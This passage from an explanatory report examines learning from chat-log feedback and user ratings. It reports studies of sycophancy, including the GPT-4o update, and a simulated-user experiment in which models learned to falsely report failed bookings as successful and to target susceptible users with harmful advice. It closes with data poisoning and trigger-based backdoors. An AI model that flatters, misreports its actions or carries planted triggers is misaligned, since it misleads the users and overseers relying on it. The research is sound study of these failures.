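Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They trained the models to give the new answer to the original request, without including the complaint. GPT-4 graded the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 hand-written questions, and on WildBench, which has harder requests from the same source as WildChat. The table gives averages over five training runs.

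| Chat log and model | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised three of the four MT-Bench scores, but lowered all four WildBench scores. One WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8, far more than the variation between runs. In every case, the training set that did best on WildBench consisted of GPT-4o-mini's answers to requests chosen at random, without looking for complaints.

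WildBench requests average about 500 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench, and are more explicit about what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. This could happen if, for example, a model learns to answer "How do I get red wine out of a rug?" with advice for wool, because it would be learning to assume something the user never said.

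The detector may have done as much damage, since only 30% of the messages it flagged as complaints were complaints when it was tested on whole conversations. If the training data had the same error rate, GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 14,000 of the 20,000 answers to address complaints that users had not made.

### Training on good and bad labels

A developer can also ignore what the complaint says and use only the fact that the user was unhappy. DPO cannot do this directly because it needs two answers to the same request. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only one answer and a label of good or bad. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For each answer, training increases the value

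$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z)\bigr) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(z - r(x,y))\bigr) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. The reference point $z$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own answers, so KTO compares each answer's gain with the typical gain. The developer can use the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to compensate for having many more labels of one kind, as in chat logs, where complaints far outnumber praise.

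The curve $\sigma$ has its steepest slope, 0.25, at the reference point, and a slope of only 0.018 four units away. An example that the model still gets badly wrong after some training therefore has little further influence. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also wastes correct labels on answers that are hard for the model to learn.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and used them to train models of 1 to 30 billion parameters with KTO. These models matched or beat models trained on the pairs with DPO. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

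Labels from chat logs produced mixed results. When Liu and colleagues applied KTO to WildChat, Mistral rose from 3.09 to 5.08 on MT-Bench and from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench. Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 24.3 on WildBench. With the LMSYS log, Mistral gained much less and Vicuna fell further. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests beat KTO in all eight comparisons. The comparisons were uneven because KTO can only make the old answers more or less likely, while GPT-4o-mini supplied better ones. Still, the results suggest that a developer with access to a stronger model gains more from its answers than from knowing which old answers users disliked.

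### Do the judges miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user complaints improve answers but that automatic evaluation fails to detect the improvement. To test this on errors whose corrections they already knew, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each one, in four different ways. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short comment from an imaginary user explaining the fix.

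Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the faulty answers twice, once with the comment and once without it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. A model that could read the complaint scored whether each revision had resolved it. A separate LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only cases where the scorer found that the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not.

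| Errors and revising model | Resolved without the complaint | Resolved with it | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In a smaller test with planted errors, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose by 32 points when the comment gave the solution, 17 points when it only named the problem, and 10 points even when the comment was just "Wrong." A comment of "Wrong" is about as informative as a thumbs-down, so most of the benefit came from the content of the complaint.

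The tests with planted errors are good evidence that LLM judges overlook corrections. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose correctly at least 97% of the time. But when it compared two separate rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the one that still contained the error 39% of the time and called a tie 6% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without the comment changed style more and substance less, and that the judge tended to reward the style. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) likewise note that LLM judges agree well with people about style, and they test separately whether the judges can tell if an answer is correct.

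The judge's mistakes also resembled those of the models it was judging. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it picked the corrected one 88% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72% of the time if it had needed the comment. A developer who filters user corrections with a similar model will therefore tend to lose the ones that model most needs. The problem varies between models. In a preliminary test with revisions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the corrected answer 95% of the time.

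### Weaker evidence from real chats

The results for real complaints are harder to interpret because the scorer judged both revisions against the complaint, and Gemini had seen the complaint when writing only one of them. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that Gemini can follow a complaint, but an answer can do what the user asked and still be worse.

People also often disagreed with the scorer. Its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors, but 0.24 on 63 real cases, which is not far above chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a remark such as "that's wrong" contains too little information to check the revision, and they treat the score for real chats as an approximation.

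This low agreement casts doubt on the 34% figure. The judge chose Gemini's complaint-informed revision 32.5% of the time across all the real complaints, and 34.0% of the time when, according to the scorer, only that revision had fixed the problem. With planted errors, the share doubled from 27% to 55%. The judge may be almost unable to recognize Gemini's real corrections, or many of the corrections the scorer identified may not have been improvements. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though Qwen's revisions give some support to the scorer, since the judge's preference for them rose from 35% to 54%.

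The researchers had also filtered the complaints, because some apply only to the user who made them. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person may want meat. A model judged that only 47.9% of complaints would improve the answer for other people asking the same question, and the experiment used only those. A human reviewer marked 86% of the model's decisions as correct.

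Liu and colleagues had no such filter, which may explain much of the conflict. If 30% of the messages they flagged were complaints, and 48% of complaints apply to other users, then only about one in seven of their training examples contained a complaint that applies to other users. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different detectors and samples. Hiding the complaint from judges explains less of the conflict, because Liu and colleagues' reward model was given the complaint in one test and still did not favour the answers that used it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model, so they have not shown that better evaluation would reverse the WildBench losses.

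Both groups may be right about what they measured. A genuine complaint helps a model fix its current answer, but unfiltered complaints are poor training data for answering future users.

### Which corrections apply to other users?

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, separated the general lessons in user feedback from the personal ones. They had a model split each feedback message into points and sort them into three groups. Points that an answer must address to fully satisfy the original request are necessary fixes. Points that it could ignore, such as a request to explain something with a cooking analogy, are optional refinements. Points that are too vague, unrelated or contradictory are unusable. Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in feedback drawn from WildChat as necessary fixes, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as unusable.

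Their system, SLIFT, trains the assistant to make the necessary fixes by default. A second component learns to suggest a refinement only where one seems to suit the request and draft answer. With a 14-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, this raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 63.8 to 66.4. When Li and colleagues trained the assistant to make both the fixes and the refinements by default, the score reached only 64.6. The gain from separating them is modest, but it fits the idea that applying personal requests to everyone does harm.

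Many necessary fixes follow from the user's request itself, so a better model could make them without being told. Most refinements give the model new information, but only about one user. Feedback is most valuable when it is both new and useful beyond that user, such as when a programmer says that the latest version of a software library no longer has the function the chatbot recommended. If the function was removed after the model's training ended, the model could not have discovered this by reviewing its own answer. But the programmer could be mistaken, and the model has no knowledge of its own to check the claim against.

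### The signal-or-noise dilemma

Feedback that differs sharply from a model's own assessment may be either information the model lacks or an error, and the model cannot distinguish the two. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call this the signal-or-noise dilemma in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*.

To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues turn each user's feedback into rules, such as "explain technical terms". The model then predicts the rules for a good answer from the request alone. A smaller model scores the distance between the predicted rules and the user's from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues assume that good feedback is much more likely than noise to be close to the model's prediction, but about as likely as noise to be far from it.

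Bayes' rule gives the consequences. Suppose that 30% of feedback is good and 70% is noise, and that good feedback is ten times as likely as noise to lie close to the model's view. If the chance for noise is $q$, the chance for good feedback is $10q$, and

$$P(\text{noise} \mid \text{close}) = \frac{0.7 \times q}{0.7 \times q + 0.3 \times 10q} = \frac{0.7}{3.7} \approx 19\%$$

At the far end, good feedback and noise are equally likely to appear, so the chances cancel:

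$$P(\text{noise} \mid \text{distant}) = \frac{0.7 \times q'}{0.7 \times q' + 0.3 \times q'} = 70\%$$

The developer therefore learns nothing more about the most distant feedback from its distance than from the overall average. Feedback at intermediate distances must be even noisier, because 70% of all feedback is noise and the close group lowers that average. If half of the good feedback is close, then 5% of the noise is also close, and 82% of the feedback outside the close group is noise.

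The low figure of 19% holds only if noise is unlike the model's view. When users and the model share a misconception, false corrections resemble that view. If good feedback is only twice as likely as noise to be close to the model's view, 54% of the close feedback is noise. Curated annotation has the same problem when contractors share a blind spot, because their agreement is mistaken for accuracy.

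Trusting only familiar feedback also limits what a model can learn, because the easier a correction is to predict, the less it adds to what the model already knows. Predictable corrections can still be useful in training, since a model may be able to list the qualities of a good answer yet write a first draft that lacks them. But these corrections mostly teach the model to use knowledge it already has. New knowledge is more likely to be found in feedback the model would not have predicted, which also contains most of the errors.

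### How UNO uses close and distant feedback

Wang and colleagues built a system, UNO, around this distinction. It groups similar requests and rules into clusters and measures each cluster's average distance from the model's view. Where the distance is small, UNO trains an add-on to the model with DPO, then has an LLM judge compare the model's answers with and without the add-on. UNO keeps the add-on only if the answers produced with it win more than 53% of the time.

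When the distance is large, or the add-on fails that test, UNO instead trains a critic to predict what users would say about a draft answer. When a new request arrives, the original model writes a draft, the critic suggests changes, and the model revises. Doubtful feedback can influence an answer this way without altering the model that writes it, but the full system takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to respond.

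The main test was MemoryBench, in which models learn from one set of conversations and then answer new requests. The table gives simple averages of the scores on the benchmark's four groups of tasks, for Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4.

| Version | Qwen3-8B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| DPO on all the pairs | 63.0 | 56.0 |
| UNO without the critic | 65.7 | 61.7 |
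| Full UNO | 66.9 | 63.6 |

Training on all the data made both models worse, while UNO improved them by 2.6 and 3.0 points. The critic accounted for close to half of the gain for Qwen3-8B and more than half for phi-4, mostly on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. This suggests that the riskier clusters contained something useful. But the critic also gives the model a second attempt at its answer, and some of the gain may come from that revision alone, since Wang and colleagues report no results for revision without a trained critic.

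The distance measure contributed less than the theory implies. According to an appendix, the judge's later test catches failed add-ons anyway, so checking the distance first saves computation but does not directly affect final quality. With Qwen3-8B, there were only 12 clusters across the four task groups. Six needed a critic, and the distance check identified four of those in advance.

The complaints in MemoryBench also came from simulated users. When Li and colleagues generated their own MemoryBench conversations, 97.0% of tasks had feedback that was relevant, justified, specific and actionable, compared with 50.4% for feedback from real WildChat users. UNO also beat the other methods when each learned from 1,200 real conversations and then answered other requests from the same collection. However, the scores came from WildReward, a model trained on reactions from that collection. The main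 results therefore show that UNO can learn from clear complaints, but are much weaker evidence of how it handles the confused or mistaken ones that create the dilemma.

### Where an expert's check would help

An expert adds most when feedback is distant from the model's view and makes a claim that other people can verify. If 60 of 200 distant corrections are good and 140 are noise, a specialist who judges 90% of each kind correctly would accept 54 good ones and 14 bad ones. This would reduce noise from 70% to 21%, about the same as in the close group. The experiments with planted errors showed that a second LLM judge is a poor substitute for an expert if it has the same knowledge gaps as the model.

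Other feedback depends on facts about the user's situation that an expert doesn't have. A textile specialist can confirm that the bleach damages wool but cannot know what the user's rug is made of. Sometimes neither the user nor a specialist can tell whether the assistant succeeded.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested such a case with small models that learned each night from the day's work. In a customer service simulation, customers could read the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the examples it selected for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. The customers were simulated and the models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, but a real customer who cannot see the booking system has the same problem. Checking the database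 would have exposed the failures without an expert.

When a developer does need a specialist, a narrow question is likely to get a more reliable answer than a broad one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found it too difficult for people to compare two long revisions, because small errors were hard to spot and the topics called for too many kinds of expertise. Their annotators agreed well with the automatic scorer when they only had to decide whether a revision had corrected a known error. A developer could show a programmer the user's claim that a function no longer exists and ask only whether the claim is true.

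## What happens when a model is trained to please its users?

The simulated customers who thanked an agent for work it had not done could not see the database. Ratings can mislead even when nothing is hidden, because people usually rate an answer before acting on it, and they like to hear that they are right. Suppose the rug's owner writes, "I'm going to use oxygen bleach on my wool rug. Good idea?" If the chatbot replies "Great plan!", the owner may give it a thumbs-up, which the log will record as a success, before the bleach damages the wool.

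Training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

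OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals to score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published three days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

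Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unclear how much of the fault came from the ratings. OpenAI also did not say whether the primary signal came from paid raters. The episode suggests that user ratings can do damage as one of several training signals, but it isn't a direct comparison of users with annotators.

Before release, the update had done well in most tests, including OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees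 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the evaluation and A/B test results.

Users began complaining right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it also helped expose it, perhaps because praise that is pleasant in one reply becomes absurd after twenty. The restored version had the problem too, since it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

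OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that users were not connecting with the safer model, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

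### How an approval score reverses a ranking

Consider two replies to the question about bleach, one that corrects the user and one that agrees. Suppose that the main reward signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.6, and that 40% of users would give the correction a thumbs-up, compared with 90% for the agreement. If the developer adds the approval rate to the reward with weight $w$, the totals are

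$$r_{\text{correct}} = 0.8 + 0.4w, \qquad r_{\text{agree}} = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

The agreeing reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.4. Training then turns this gap into behaviour. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{k\,(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

where $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. The table assumes that $k$ is 10, that these are the only two replies, and that the model agreed 20% of the time before training.

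| Weight on approval | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Model agrees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 83% |

At a weight of 0.2, the correction still scores higher, but the model agrees with the user more than twice as often as it would without the approval term. An added signal can therefore weaken a safeguard well before it changes which response scores higher.

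Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result for any number of answers. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The change in how often the model agrees is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(A,\, e^{kr}\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{kr}\bigr]}$$

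with the right-hand side calculated over the answers of the starting model. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have the higher values of $e^{kr}$. A model that is almost certain of the truth has some protection, because training only reweights answers it might already give. In the example, if the model had agreed 0.1% of the time at the start, even the largest weight in the table would raise this to only 2%.

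Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all. The answers that did not agree scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of samples made agreement more common on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and less common on the rest.

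### Finding the users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback from sensible users would outweigh feedback from the few who reward bad advice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

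At first every simulated user gave ratings that the model could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage violence or drug use when users said they wanted it. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It left out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

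The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate advice. Feedback from the majority did not prevent this because the model earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently.

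A deployed assistant with access to a user's past conversations may have similar cues, and OpenAI observed that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been this susceptible, that would have been 10 million people.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the training material, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by bringing up the weather.

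Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

This experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad advice, although the targeting occurred even when no user was described as gullible. The models were small and are now old. The researchers found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test anything near the frontier.

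The experiment also points to an advantage of curated annotation. A model usually knows nothing about the contractor who will rate its answer, so it can learn to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Training on human feedback can still produce models that mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions, as Wen and colleagues found in a 2024 study with real people.

### What flattery does to people, and how they rate it

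Experiments confirm that people often prefer advice that does them no good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. The table shows how the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the critical one.

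| Measure | Imagined conflicts | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Even so, participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and were more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

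The flattering chatbot was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When readers there had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Every participant in these experiments received either approval or disapproval, so the experiments do not show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) makes that comparison. In the study, 1,510 people said which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, such as how much money to invest or give away, then talked to a chatbot or to nobody before deciding. About 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured the user's leaning, yet it moved people who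 leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

When the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter more, most of this benefit disappeared, and the gap between the two groups was no longer clearly different from the gap without a chatbot. Flattery therefore seems to remove some of the value of advice without necessarily making it worse than no advice. A puzzle experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) fits this view. People tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and 29.5% of those who received random examples that fitted the rule found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked to an ordinary GPT chatbot, which tended to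 offer examples that confirmed their guesses.

Users also like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar limit with GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave the model different instructions, tested how often it answered correctly when a simulated user pressed for a different answer, and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or improve an email.

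| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | least respectful and satisfying |
| None | 59.6% | higher |
| Agree and validate strongly | 8.7% | no clear difference from no instructions |

Users in this study gave the most accurate version lower ratings, but they did not rate extra flattery higher. The quality of the finished emails did not differ clearly between versions, though only about 200 people did the writing task, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. A developer who optimized for these ratings would have a reason to make the model less willing to correct people, but little reason to make it more flattering. The GPT-4o update did flatter users heavily and still won its A/B test, but it also differed from earlier versions in other ways, so the flattery may not be what test users liked.

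### Anonymous votes

Public voting sites remove some of the social pressure, because voters compare two anonymous answers and learn which models wrote them only afterwards. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which grew out of the same project as the LMSYS-Chat-1M log. Its votes rank models, and developers can also train on votes of this kind. The usual worry here is style, since a longer or better-formatted answer can look more thorough. The site's operators raised the problem themselves in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which reports that the ranking changed when they corrected for length and formatting. They later added corrections for emoji and emotional tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

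The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes on 116 models. It extended the Bradley-Terry model so that the odds of winning depend on differences in style as well as on which models wrote the answers. After accounting for length and other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 17% for a more varied vocabulary and 8% for greater length.

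Each of these effects is small in a single vote. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. But many models are close in quality, so small advantages can change their ranking. With all the corrections applied, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48.

The corrected ranking may not be more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the correction brought the ranking closer to the test results. A long answer may win because it is more complete, in which case correcting for length removes a real advantage. In *RSI Arena* (2026), human ratings across ten models and 795 votes had a correlation of 0.78 with the length of a model's answers and 0.73 with its progress on benchmarks. Ten models are too few to tell whether people were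 voting for length or for ability.

Voters don't check every fact. The operators of the French site acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some people may vote without reading both answers carefully. Surge AI goes further, claiming that LMArena's voters do not fact-check at all, but it sells paid annotation and has an interest in discrediting the free alternative. However, the economist Caoui estimates from LMArena data that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and 71% for coding, which suggests that users notice and value substance as well as style.

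### Why payment alone is no cure

Paid raters have tastes similar to those of ordinary users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference labels and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The labels came from Anthropic's 2022 collection, in which paid crowdworkers judged answers to their own messages, as ordinary users do.

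Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because raters who share a misconception in the prompt will prefer answers that repeat it. If so, having contractors rate answers to other people's prompts should reduce the problem. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and results from Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. On a seven-point scale, people who only imagined a conflict rated the flattering reply 0.64 and 0.90 points higher than the critical one, while people discussing their own conflict rated it 0.46 points higher. Contractors who try to judge an answer from the user's point of view are in much the same position as the people who imagined a conflict. The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, though, because the first read one reply and the second had a conversation.

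Raters can also mistake polish for accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Users also know things that contractors don't, and a developer who discarded all user approval would lose that information. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A response that looks like flattery to a contractor may be what the user needed. For example, someone who asks for help with a eulogy may want encouragement more than criticism of the second paragraph. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them,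 including fears that ChatGPT validated harmful thoughts. But other people valued the support, and some used it as an accessible form of therapy.

### Outcomes, fact-checks and separate tests

One response is to wait before asking for a rating, as OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction suggests. This would help the rug's owner, who would know by the next day that the bleach had damaged the wool. Waiting may not help with personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People with the flattering chatbot consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with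 the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

Return visits have the same weakness, since test users came back more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A better measure records what happened instead of how the user felt about it, such as whether an edit stays in the code, which Cursor measures, or whether a booking exists. Both can still mislead, because faulty code sometimes stays in a program for years, but flattering the user does not improve either result. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the outcome that matters may be whether the two people made up, and the developer will rarely find out.

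A developer can pay raters to check an answer's factual claims and tell the raters to ignore whether the answer agrees with the user. OpenAI has contractors who grade ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy. But raters may still lack the time or expertise to check the claims. When Wu and Aji had evaluators score qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall judgement, evaluations by language models improved significantly, but those by crowd workers did not.

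Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a belief known to be false. They prove that, with the right penalty, training does not increase sycophancy and otherwise changes the model's behaviour as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under strong optimization may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as accepting the user's framing without comment.

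Even with these measures, models still need a test specifically for sycophancy before release, and people can run one. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a questionnaire about uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement, a very large difference. People who enjoy flattery may therefore still recognize it when a researcher asks about it directly, whereas a thumbs-up button records only whether they liked the answer.

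Such a test must also cover different kinds of users, or it will miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A developer could ask the model the same question with several user histories and check whether its advice gets worse when the user seems dependent or easily led. Williams and colleagues caution that the test conversations need to resemble those used in training, because the cues that trigger the behaviour may not appear elsewhere. In practice, therefore, only the developer can run the most informative version of the test.

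## Can outsiders poison a model through the data they supply?

People who upvote flattery usually mean no harm, but other users may try to damage a model. Microsoft faced such users in 2016 when it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young adults and learned from the people who talked to it. Tay began posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that the company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a flaw it did not describe, and that it deleted as many as 96,000 tweets.

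Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a crude case. Some of its offensive tweets reportedly came from users who asked it to repeat their words, which a chatbot can do without learning anything. It also failed in public within hours, so the problem was easy for Microsoft to notice. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change the resulting model's behaviour. It is slower and harder to notice. The attacker's examples have to get past the developer's filters and through a round of training, and the damage may then appear only in answers to certain questions.

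### What each outsider controls

An attacker might plant a false fact, for example that oxygen bleach is safe for wool. An attacker might also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model might then recommend bleach for wool only when the question contains a particular phrase. Poisoned data can also make the model comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse, or bias it, perhaps towards one brand of stain remover. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a systematic political bias the least worrying kind of planted behaviour because ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because testers do not know the trigger.

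What an attacker can do depends on how the data reaches the developer.

| Outsider | Controls | Does not control | Known to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | prompts, follow-ups, ratings, number of accounts | the wording of the model's answers | often only as an account |
| Paid annotator | labels, and in some projects prompts or demonstrations | which items arrive, other people's labels | yes, at least to the vendor |
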